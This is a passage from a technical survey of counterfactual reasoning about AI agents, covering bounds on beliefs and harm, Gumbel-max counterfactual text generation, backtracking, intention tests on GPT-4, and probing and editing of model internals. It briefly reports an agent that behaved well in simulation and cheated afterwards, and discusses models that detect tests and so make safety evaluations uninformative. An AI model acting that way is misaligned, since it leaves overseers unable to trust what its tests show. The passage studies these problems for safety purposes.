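Bellot and colleagues take this as a sign that bounds are possible even when the agent's goal is slightly wrong. They are, but this assumption alone can never rule out a decision, because it leaves the best case for every decision at 1 and no worst case can exceed 1. To rule one out, the observer would also have to know that the program rarely counts a failed treatment as a success.

The LessWrong post *Poker example* describes a related difficulty. The same play could come from someone who thinks she has the better hand and wants to make money, or from someone who thinks she has the worse hand and wants to lose money. Grounding removes this ambiguity in the training environment because it fixes what the agent believes there, so a grounded program that keeps choosing the more effective treatment isn't trying to keep people ill. But many goals could still lead to the same choices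 in training and to different ones elsewhere.

The bounds also allow for every model that fits the data, however contrived. Model B, in which treatment 0 works and treatment 1 fails for every type whose blood pressure the second drug changes, counts as much as a simpler model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed giving each theory a probability based on the data. This could yield sharper predictions, but it requires choosing beforehand which theories are plausible.

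### Does the agent consider its decisions fair?

The same approach applies to an agent's beliefs about what its decisions do to people. Suppose a bank's program approves loans, its utility is 1 if the borrower repays, and 70% of its borrowers from group A repay. The program's model also predicts what percentage of these same people would have repaid if they had belonged to group B. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between the two percentages the counterfactual fairness gap, and say that an agent "intends" to be fair if the gap is always zero.

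Grounding fixes the 70%, but the records never show a person from group A as a member of group B. The second figure can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and the gap anything from −0.7 to 0.3. In general, if E is the average utility for people in the first group, the gap lies between −E and 1 − E, and these bounds are tight. The range always includes zero, so the observer can never show that the agent intends to be unfair. Nor can the observer show that the agent is close to fair, because the range is always 1 wide.

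This result applies to an agent grounded in a single environment where nobody has intervened on group membership. If the program were also grounded in an environment where everyone belonged to group B, the observer could find the missing figure by the same subtraction that gave 0.31 for the robot. It is hard to say what such an experiment would be for something like race or gender.

Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which compares the utility of a decision for two groups when an intervention fixes every other observed characteristic. They point out that behaviour does constrain this quantity, but only weakly. By their formula, the range of possible values is again at least 1 wide and always includes zero, so behaviour rules out only some extreme values.

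### Does the agent expect to do harm?

Under a common definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under some default decision. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected harm is the probability that the chosen decision fails and the default would have succeeded.

Take the original patients, without the second drug, and let treatment 1 be the default. It cures 60% of them, while treatment 0 cures 40%. Suppose the program considers giving everyone treatment 0. If q is the share of patients whom either treatment would cure, the share harmed is 0.6 − q. Since q can't be negative or greater than 0.4, the harm lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In general,

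max(0, E_default − E_chosen) ≤ harm ≤ min(E_default, 1 − E_chosen),

where the E's are the two success rates. A grounded agent has the right success rates, so its own estimate of the harm must lie in this range.

Bellot and colleagues print a different formula, with a lower limit of max(0, E_default + E_chosen − 1) and an upper limit of min(E_default, E_chosen). These are the bounds on q, the probability that both decisions would succeed. In the example, they give a range from 0 to 0.4, but the harm can't be 0 when 20% fewer patients recover, and it could be as high as 0.6. The paper defines harm correctly. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which cites a result from Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, originally 2000) that gives the correct formula. The mistake is in both the preprint and the published ICML version, and no correction seems to have appeared.

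Tian and Pearl found their bounds by linear programming. They treated the share of each kind of case as an unknown, wrote the data as linear equations, and computed the smallest and largest possible values of the quantity they wanted. Each extra assumption adds an equation. For example, if treatment 1 works for everyone treatment 0 works for, then q is 0.4 and the harm is exactly 0.2.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal graph to narrow such bounds further. The medical example shows how this can work. If we know that the treatments don't affect blood pressure, we can calculate the harm separately for each level:

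- Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half, so switching to treatment 0 harms exactly half of them, or 20% of all patients.
- Among the other 60%, each treatment cures a third. They may cure the same third or different ones, so switching harms between none and a third of these patients, or up to 20% of all patients.

The total harm is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4.

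Even the correct formula is of limited use for judging what an agent actually does. A grounded agent that maximizes recovery won't choose a decision that succeeds less often than the default, so for its real choices in training, the lower limit on the harm it expects is always 0. An observer can set an upper limit on that harm but can't show that the agent expects any. For example, if the chosen treatment cures 95% of patients, the agent can expect to harm at most 5%.

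### Do real agents fit the assumptions?

The paper by Bellot and colleagues is theoretical and doesn't test the bounds on trained agents. Later work gives some evidence about whether language models' behaviour fits the assumptions behind the bounds.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from 2025, as it moved around a grid where the researchers knew the best action at every step. Across 200 runs with 3,194 decisions in total, they used some of the model's actions to infer how much it seemed to value each position, then used these values to predict its other actions. They correctly predicted 45.2% of the actions it took after reasoning, but only 29.2% of those it had to take immediately. The same method recovered far more of the pattern in a perfect planner's actions, so the method alone does not explain the low figures.

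In three examples from the same study, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. An observer who assumed that the model acts on its beliefs would have ruled out that move. The bounds could therefore fail for this kind of model even in a situation it understands, although a stronger model may come closer to meeting their assumptions.

One could also ask a language model what it believes or what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave this evidence aside because a model's answers may not match its behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check. Suppose a robot reports an 80% chance of a clear highway on many days, but takes the highway on only some of them. If the highway is clear more often on the days when the robot takes it, the robot's choice must reflect something that its stated probability leaves out. The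 paper proves that in this case, no agent who chooses nearly rationally could hold the stated probabilities as its real beliefs, whatever its utility function. An observer shouldn't use stated beliefs that fail this test to predict the agent's choices, though passing it doesn't prove that the stated beliefs are real.

Other options are to look inside the agent or to run it in a simulation of the new situation. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares these two approaches. A simulation can replace the bounds only if the agent behaves the same way in simulation as it would in reality. One agent in Langlois and Everitt's experiments learned to behave well under simulation and cheat afterwards.

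*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests. Tests can reveal bad behaviour, but if a model can detect signs that it is being tested, good results may fit several accounts of what it is really like. We can put this in terms of the bounds by treating "this is a test" as a variable that real use sets to "no". If all the records come from tests, then p = 0, and the expected utility of every decision in real use can be anything from 0 to 1. More tests of the same kind would not narrow that range. The observer would need records from real use or some reason to think that the agent's model treats tests and real use alike.

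## What would the agent have done on one particular occasion?

The bounds in the last section were wide because the observer could not see the agent's world model. Even an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly cannot answer some questions. Suppose a robot turns left at a fork on half of dry days and half of wet days. Today was dry and it turned left. The observer cannot tell from the policy whether it would have turned left if today had been wet.

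It is tempting to answer "with probability 1/2", but that only tells us how often the robot turns left on wet days in general. A question about today keeps the latent variables as they were, including whatever randomness made the robot turn left. The answer therefore depends on how that randomness enters the policy. Here are three structural causal models of the robot, which tosses one or two coins each day:

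| Model | Dry day | Wet day | Chance of left if wet, given left when dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | left on heads | left on heads | 1 |
| Reversed rule | left on heads | left on tails | 0 |
| Separate coins | left if coin A is heads | left if coin B is heads | 1/2 |

A robot that secretly switches between the first two rules from day to day could give any other value between 0 and 1. The policy is the same in every case, and no experiment can distinguish the models by observing the robot's turns, because no day is both dry and wet.

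In general, if an agent takes an action with probability p in the actual situation and q in the other, the chance that it would have taken the same action in the other situation lies between

max(0, p + q − 1)/p and min(p, q)/p.

The delivery robot takes the highway on 90% of clear days and 10% of icy ones. If it took the highway on a clear day, the chance that it would have done so had the day been icy is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If it instead took the side road on a clear day, which is rare, the chance that it would also have done so had the day been icy can be anything from 0 to 1, even though it takes the side road on 90% of icy days. We often most want to ask about unusual choices like this one, but knowing the policy doesn't narrow the answer here, and it guarantees a single answer in every case only if the policy is deterministic.

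### A rule for the randomness

When an agent has two possible actions, a common assumption is monotonicity, which means that if it took one action, it would still have taken that action in any situation that makes the action at least as likely. Under this assumption, which no data on the robot's choices can test, the robot would certainly have turned left on a wet day.

With more actions, monotonicity isn't enough. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes, which we can read as four routes:

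| Route | Actual probability | Probability in the other situation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Suppose the agent took route 2. A program can choose a route at random by laying the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. If it lists the routes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, route 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5. In the other situation, that stretch belongs to route 3, so the agent would have taken route 3. If the program lists route 4 before route 3, the same stretch belongs to route 4, so the answer depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the routes. Route 3 is also an odd answer because the change made route 3 less likely and left route 2 as likely as before.

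Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that excludes such answers, which they call counterfactual stability. If the agent took action i, it could have taken another action j in the changed situation only if

p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ,

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the change. Only route 4 has a higher ratio than route 2, so the agent would have taken either route 2 or route 4.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It works like this:

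1. For each action j, draw a random number uⱼ between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ). This gives gⱼ a Gumbel distribution.
2. Take the action with the highest score, ln pⱼ + gⱼ. This reproduces the probabilities pⱼ exactly.
3. For a counterfactual, infer which values of g fit the action that the agent took. Keep those values, replace each pⱼ with p′ⱼ, and see which action now has the highest score.

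Since g stays fixed, another action can overtake the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor. The chance that the agent would have taken the same action i works out as

1 / (pᵢ · Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ)).

In the example this is 1/(0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2)), or about 0.77. The agent would have stayed on route 2 with probability 0.77 and taken route 4 with probability 0.23.

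Other models also satisfy the stability condition and can give different numbers. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove that the noise must be Gumbel if we also assume that the agent has more than two options, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each option's fixed score, and chooses the option with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this model of choice in 1927. Ravfogel and colleagues say they adopt it mainly because of precedent.

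### Patients who might have lived

Oberst and Sontag designed their model for randomness in an agent's environment, and they tried it on simulated patients with sepsis. A simulated doctor who knew everything about the patients treated 1,000 of them, choosing a random alternative treatment 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. From the remaining data they learned a model of how patients respond, and used it to find a new treatment policy. The new policy scored higher than the doctor's under two standard evaluation methods, but it did much worse when they ran it in the simulator.

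To find out why, they computed what would have happened to each patient under the new policy, keeping the latent randomness the same. About 10% of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. They examined one of these patients and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model had no glucose variable, so it predicted a quick recovery.

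The counterfactual for this patient was wrong but still useful, because it was specific enough for a doctor to check against the patient's records. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactuals over all patients gives the same expected reward as simulating the new policy directly, so the choice of the Gumbel-max model affects which patients the policy appears to save but not how well it appears to do overall.

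### Rewriting a text with the same randomness

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had models draw tokens by the Gumbel-max rule and saved the state of the random number generator at each position. They could then change a word and regenerate the rest with the same random numbers.

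In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but loses everything she loves. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. When the model continued from there with fresh randomness, the story diverged after a few words. Reusing the original randomness kept the second sentence the same, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words of the story, while replacing "sea" with "blue" gave it a happy ending.

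They also took 2,000 answers to users' questions and made two separate changes to each, one in the first half and one in the second. They measured edit distance relative to length, where edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. For both models, text regenerated with the original randomness was closer to the original answer than text regenerated with fresh randomness. On Llama, the method of laying probabilities end to end also produced closer text than fresh randomness did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did.

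Ravfogel and colleagues start from existing text, for which nobody saved the random values used to generate it. Their algorithm draws Gumbel values that could have produced the text and then runs an altered model with those values. They used it to test an edit meant to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The edit also had side effects on sentences that began with words from random Wikipedia articles, where the normalized edit distance between the original and counterfactual versions was 10–15%. The other ways of altering a model that they tried were less precise.

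If an edit left every probability unchanged, the regenerated sentence would be identical to the original under any rule for the randomness. The differences therefore show that the edit affected unrelated text, but their size depends partly on the choice of Gumbel-max.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the method to agents that act on an environment. To find out what would have happened if the user had worded a request differently, it replays the language model's randomness, which is known. The environment's randomness is latent, so a neural network estimates it from what the agent did and what happened next.

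For such agents, the same token may mean different actions in different contexts. Suppose an agent picks option B from a menu, and we ask what it would have picked if the menu had been in a different order. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always makes the observed token more likely in the counterfactual, so it would favour "B" even though B now stands for a different option. The paper proposes comparing high-level actions instead of tokens.

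### Is the answer a fact or a convention?

If a program uses the Gumbel-max rule and someone has saved its random state, anyone can rerun it to find out what it would have written about Captain Maeve. The result is a fact about the whole program, including the part that draws the tokens. A program that drew them by another rule with the same probabilities might have written a different story, and no amount of ordinary output would show which rule a program used.

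Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the generator, isn't enough to determine what the agent would have done, because a seed fixes the sequence of random draws but not which draw goes with which word. Chatzi and colleagues note that if we feed the first part of an answer back to the model as input, the first draw no longer goes to the first word of the answer. They avoid this by matching draws to positions in the text. That is a sensible choice, but if the altered text needs one more token to say the same thing, every later draw falls on a different part of the sentence.

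I think the answer is a fact about the agent only if the rules for drawing and matching are both part of the agent. For a person, or a program whose sampler we don't know, Gumbel-max is a convention. It is reasonable for many purposes, because it changes the outcome only where the probabilities give some reason to. But it is a poor basis for blaming an agent for what it would have done, since an equally good model of the same agent may give the opposite answer.

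### When the uncertainty builds up

One can report the range of answers instead of choosing a convention, as one can when a game has several equilibria. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) does this for sequences of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. It represents each possible value of the latent randomness as a table listing the next state for every combination of state and action. With three states and two actions there are 3⁶ = 729 such tables, and the number grows very quickly. The observed probabilities don't determine how common each table is, so in principle one has to search over all the possibilities. Lally and colleagues found formulas that give the exact bounds without this search.

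Without further assumptions, the bounds on a counterfactual probability are often 0 and 1. Even moderately wide bounds become uninformative over a long sequence. If the chance of staying on course is between 0.8 and 1 at each of ten steps, the chance of staying on course throughout may be anywhere from 0.11 to 1. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability, and also that an outcome which could have happened but didn't should not become more likely in the counterfactual. In their toy example, an outcome normally has probability 0.6. Its counterfactual probability is 0.65 under Gumbel-max, 0.6 under their two assumptions, and anything from 0 to 1 without either assumption.

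In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also allow for error in the ordinary probabilities, which are estimated from limited data. They look for the smallest number of changed actions that would have achieved a given expected reward in every model that fits the data and their assumptions. For example, changing a sepsis patient's dose at one step might have been enough according to the best estimate, but not according to other estimates that the data also support. Their method would then have to change more than that one dose.

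### Which other action, and for how long?

The fewest changes that would have led to success are only one possible baseline, or alternative to compare with what happened. A question such as "Would the robot have been late if it hadn't turned left?" doesn't specify a baseline. Suppose the robot turns left 50% of the time, turns right 40% of the time and waits 10% of the time. It would have been on time if it had turned right and late if it had waited. If we rule out turning left and keep the relative probabilities of the other two actions, it would have been on time with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These three answers use the same model and latent variables but different baselines.

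We must also say how long the change lasts. Suppose the robot turned left at the first fork and right at the second, and found its customer. If it had turned right at the first fork, it would have reached a different fork, where the customer is on the left. If we change only the first turn and replay the recorded second one, the robot misses the customer, but if we let it follow its policy from the new place, it may well turn left and find the customer.

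Researchers differ in what they change. Oberst and Sontag replace the policy from beginning to end. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a property of the scene at a single moment, such as an object's position, and simulates what follows. In one physics test, adding a module that learns causal structure raised a model's score for picking out the correct altered future from 11.0 to 41.0. When several agents act together, the others may respond to the change, and *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) simulates their responses too.

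Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, then changed a person's sex and regenerated the income with the same randomness. In one version they kept everything listed between sex and income, such as marital status and occupation, and in the other they let the model regenerate those entries too. In both versions, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when they became men. The changes in income varied more when the other entries were also regenerated. The original records had the same median income for both sexes, so comparing the medians would not have revealed any effect.

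### Changing the present or tracing it back

All these methods change something and then follow the consequences forwards. Backtracking keeps the causal rules as they are and asks which earlier circumstances would have led to the change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* gives a numerical example, which we can read as a robot's morning. The robot checks the road for one minute per centimetre of snow, plus or minus a latent factor of its own. Its delay in minutes equals the centimetres of snow plus the minutes of checking, plus or minus a latent factor for traffic:

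snow = U₁, checking = snow + U₂, delay = snow + checking + U₃.

One morning there was 1 cm of snow, the robot checked for 2 minutes and the delay was 2 minutes. This means that U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would the delay have been if the robot had checked for 3 minutes?

| Where the extra minute comes from | Snow | Checking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody sets the checking time to 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
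| The robot's own latent factor | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| More snow | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Half from each | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The first row is the intervention, and the other three are backtracking answers. To choose among these, the paper adds a probability distribution over how close each alternative set of latent values is to the actual one. If changes in snow and in the robot's own factor are equally likely under this distribution, the average answer is 3.5. If snow is much less likely to change, the average approaches 3, the same answer as for the intervention.

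Choosing between intervention and backtracking can change the answer a great deal. On a day when the delivery robot took the side road, intervention gives a probability of 0.31 that it would have been on time on the highway. If we backtrack by redrawing the robot's random choice but not whether there was ice that day, the probability is 0.80, the usual probability of a clear road. This is because the robot's taking the side road is evidence of ice, and the supposed highway trip is equally strong evidence against it. If we redraw the ice as well, the actual day no longer matters and the answer is 0.97, the share of highway trips in the log that were on time.

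The intervention is still the right way to judge the robot's choice, but backtracking is better for diagnosis, such as asking what must have been different for the robot to take the highway. People seem to use both. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* cites experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants backtracked more when asked about the causes of a supposed event. When asked about its effects, most did not backtrack.

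Backtracking can't replace interventions for questions about effects, because it ignores the direction of the arrows. If two variables always have the same value, backtracking gives the same answers whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a latent variable causes both. Backtracking can also change which events count as causes. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), two people throw rocks at a bottle and only the first person's rock hits it. Suppose the closest alternative in which the second person doesn't throw is one in which neither does. Then the bottle would have survived if the second person hadn't thrown, so the second person's throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking.

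Sometimes backtracking gives no answer. If a robot's program never sends it onto an icy highway, no values of the latent variables would have made it drive onto one. To suppose that it did, we have to override its action or change the program.

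## What would the agent have done if it had believed or wanted something else?

Even if a robot's program never sends it onto a highway it believes is icy, we can ask what it would have done if it had believed the highway was clear, or if it had cared less about being on time. These questions treat the robot's belief and goal as variables between what it observes and what it does. Both variables are latent because a log of routes and arrivals doesn't record them.

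Suppose the delivery robot's ice sensor is dirty, and the robot gives the highway a 0.5 probability of being clear. As before, arriving on time is worth 10 points and taking the side road loses 3. The highway is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the side road 7, so the robot takes the side road. If its belief had been 0.8, the highway would have been worth 8, and the robot would have taken it. It would also have taken the highway if punctuality had been worth only 5 points, making the highway worth 2.5 and the side road 2. Changing either the belief or the goal leads to the same route, which is one reason we can rarely infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour alone.

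Changing the belief and changing the ice have different effects. In the graph, arrows run from the ice to the sensor reading, from the reading to the belief, and from the belief and the goal to the route. If we set the belief to "clear" on an icy day, the robot takes the highway and arrives late. If we set the ice to "clear", the belief probably changes too, and the robot arrives on time. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) calls the breaks in causal law that we imagine when we keep the past fixed "small miracles". When we set the belief, the small miracle happens between the sensor reading and the belief.

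### Intending an outcome

People often explain an action by what the agent was trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of intention with a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome.

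In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurance pays 10 and the garage is worth 4 to him, the fire gains him 6 and leaving the garage alone gains him nothing. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, his payoffs would stay the same and he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

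Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The main condition is that for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π].

No smaller subset of Y may satisfy the condition. Suppose Alice gives to charity, which costs her 5, because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could get one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. If she could get two, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she wouldn't donate. Each benefit belongs to a pair that satisfies the condition, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because adding it to a pair makes no difference.

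Under the full definition, an agent can also intend an outcome on some occasions and not on others. A recommender may show addictive videos in order to keep a user watching. If the user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender still gets its reward, but it doesn't intend that outcome, because the same thing would have happened whatever it had shown.

The expected utilities come from the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way, because in his model the pedestrian was somebody else.

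The definition deliberately leaves out side effects that the agent foresees but doesn't want. Under this definition, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance on it does not intend the passengers' deaths. Legal theory has a separate notion of indirect intent for such cases, so a court would need more than this definition to decide who is to blame.

### When the test changes more than the outcome

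We usually can't inspect an agent's model and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which checks whether the agent's policy changes when the outcome is guaranteed and the agent knows it. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent plays optimally after every such change and departs from the alternative policy only when it benefits from doing so.

The test has been tried on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

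In a harder case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. GPT-4 changed its behaviour when told that the user already had this knowledge, so on a naive reading of the test, it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case, like Louis, it did not intend the outcome. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they say, the outcome may have been intentional.

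In both explanations, the added sentence secured the outcome but also changed a belief or a goal. A control could help separate these effects. If GPT-4 also refuses when the user names the explosive without claiming to know how to make it, the refusal is no evidence of whether GPT-4 wanted the user to learn.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) computes an "intention quotient" for an episode and measures the agent's agency in it. If the agency is too low or the quotient falls between two thresholds, one episode is not enough evidence, so the method generates similar scenarios and averages over them.

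### Separate channels for beliefs and desires

A cleaner way to change a belief is to build a network that represents beliefs separately. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network, which predicts where simulated pedestrians are going. The simulation has 24 destinations of six kinds, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and believes that certain places are closed, although all of them are open. On each walk, the pedestrian picks a kind of place according to their preferences, then a destination of that kind that they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest path to it.

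The network receives a pedestrian's earlier walks and part of the current one. It first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs in separate channels, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. The researchers trained it on the pedestrians' true mental states, so they know what each channel is supposed to represent. They can edit one channel, leave the other unchanged and recompute the prediction.

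With half of the path visible, the researchers replaced the estimated preferences with a preference for a different kind of place. This raised the predicted probability of that kind by about a third of the total probability on average. They then marked the pedestrian's actual destination as believed closed and other places of its kind as believed open. The destination's probability fell by only 1.5 percentage points for pedestrians the network had trained on and 2.4 for new ones. The 1.5-point drop was no longer clearly different from zero after they allowed for repeated walks by the same pedestrians.

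In this simulation, nobody heads for a place they believe is closed, so the probability of going there should be zero after the belief edit. But the edit removed less than half of the probability. One reason may be that the network hardly uses the belief channel. The accuracy of a version without that channel was within one percentage point.

Another reason is that the edit leaves the path walked so far unchanged. Suppose a pedestrian is halfway to a café. If she had believed from the start that it was closed, she would never have taken this road, but if she comes to believe it now, she will look for somewhere else from where she stands. The network's input still includes the first half of her walk to the café, which is strong evidence that she is going there and can counteract the edited belief.

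Doering and colleagues ran a second test in which the belief or preference changes halfway. They gave the simulated pedestrian the edited mental state and let the simulation draw a new destination. The edited network's top prediction matched this destination 6–22% of the time, and its top five included it 33–47% of the time. Random guessing among 24 places would give 4% and 21%. Even a perfect predictor would often miss because the simulation draws destinations at random. However, belief edits did worse than preference edits when there were many false beliefs. Doering and colleagues describe the results as showing consistency, not full prediction of what the pedestrians would have done.

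If the agent's belief had been different from the start, its earlier actions would have changed, and so would the environment's responses. Finding out what would have happened therefore requires replaying the whole episode. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* replays episodes with a reworded request. A request is easier to change than a belief because it is a known piece of text at the beginning.

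### Reading a belief is not the same as controlling an action

Most networks have no variable labelled as a belief, so researchers can train a probe, a simple program that predicts some fact about the situation from the network's internal activity. Even if the probe succeeds, editing the pattern it uses may not change what the agent does. Suppose one internal variable, B, drives the action, and another, C, merely copies B. A probe can read the belief perfectly by observing C, but intervening to set C to a new value doesn't change the action.

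*The belief-action gap in language model agents* tested both reading and editing on gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned about its move, probes correctly decoded whether it held the key in 100% of held-out cases and its position to within one cell in 95.5%. After reasoning, these figures fell to 89.5% and 60.8%. Yet the model's actions fitted the decoded beliefs and inferred preferences better after reasoning, so sharper beliefs did not explain the improvement, as far as the probes could measure.

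The researchers then tried to redirect the model's choice by editing its written reasoning or its internal activity:

| Edit | Switched to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence saying that the second-choice action is correct, when the eventual action has a probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| Same sentence, when that probability is at least 0.95 | 62.5% |
| Push internal activity in a direction associated with the intended action | 3.6% |
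| Push it equally far in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activity with that from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning | 20.8% |

The last figure is for the layer where the edit worked best. In another experiment, the researchers combined the description of one situation with reasoning about a different one. The model gave a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the action that suited the reasoning, and only 0.13–0.17 to the action that suited the described situation.

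Editing the written reasoning controlled the action much better than the internal edits did, but neither kind of edit isolates a belief. The added sentence recommends an action and gives no new information about the grid. The internal edits targeted a place where a probe could read how settled the model's choice was, which is different from what it believed or which action it preferred. As the researchers say, their failed edits don't rule out that the network uses the information there, since other edits might have worked.

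### States the network never enters

Some language models do part of their reasoning in internal states instead of words. Li, Bai and colleagues studied models with six such states in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). They replaced one state with zeros, kept the earlier ones, and recomputed the later ones and the answer. On school mathematics problems, this changed the answer in 10–20% of cases or more for several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed the answer in fewer than 10% of cases. Some states mattered more than others, and an early state often influenced a late one without acting through those in between.

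Replacing a step with a row of zeros and actually rerunning everything after it shows that the answer depends on that step, but not what the step represents, because a row of zeros doesn't stand for any particular belief. Different methods also gave different results for when a model had made up its mind. On yes-or-no questions, scoring the two answers directly suggested that the model committed to an answer early, but a probe found that support for the other answer lasted until the final step.

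Li and colleagues compared six kinds of edit, including setting states to zero, replacing them with average states and adding noise, and found similar patterns across the steps. They still warn that strong edits may put the network into states it doesn't normally reach.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit can put a network into an unnatural state. Suppose the network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the disc's edge, we get (r, r). This point is √2 · r (about 1.41r) from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though each coordinate came from a natural state. Three common editing methods produced unnatural states in real networks too.

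An edit that moves the network's state outside its natural range is harmless if the later layers ignore the direction in which it left that range, because the result is then the same as for a natural state. But the unnatural state may activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. An edit meant to make a robot believe the road is clear could then send it onto the highway for a reason unrelated to how it normally acts on that belief.

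In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then made 1.4 million edits, for example to make a model continue a sentence about a king with "she" instead of "he". They switched the hidden pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

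One popular method searches for the direction whose replacement best produces the expected answer. When it could search freely in the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the hidden pathways. This range excludes the hardest-to-detect design. An edited state's distance from the nearest natural states was worse than guessing at identifying these false successes.

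Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers, in which they forced each unit back into its natural range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored 0.82–1.00 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range. It scored only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

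It is less clear how often this happens in unaltered networks. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one task when the researchers barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer. The check could have missed unnatural combinations in all of these models.

If we keep the past fixed and change only the robot's belief about the ice, the rest of its internal state still carries the sensor's evidence of ice, and that combination may never occur naturally. If we also change the evidence, by feeding the robot a picture of a clear road, its state is more natural, but the picture may affect the route in other ways. To fully specify a "different belief" in a network, we therefore have to say what else changes with it.

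### If the model did not suspect a test

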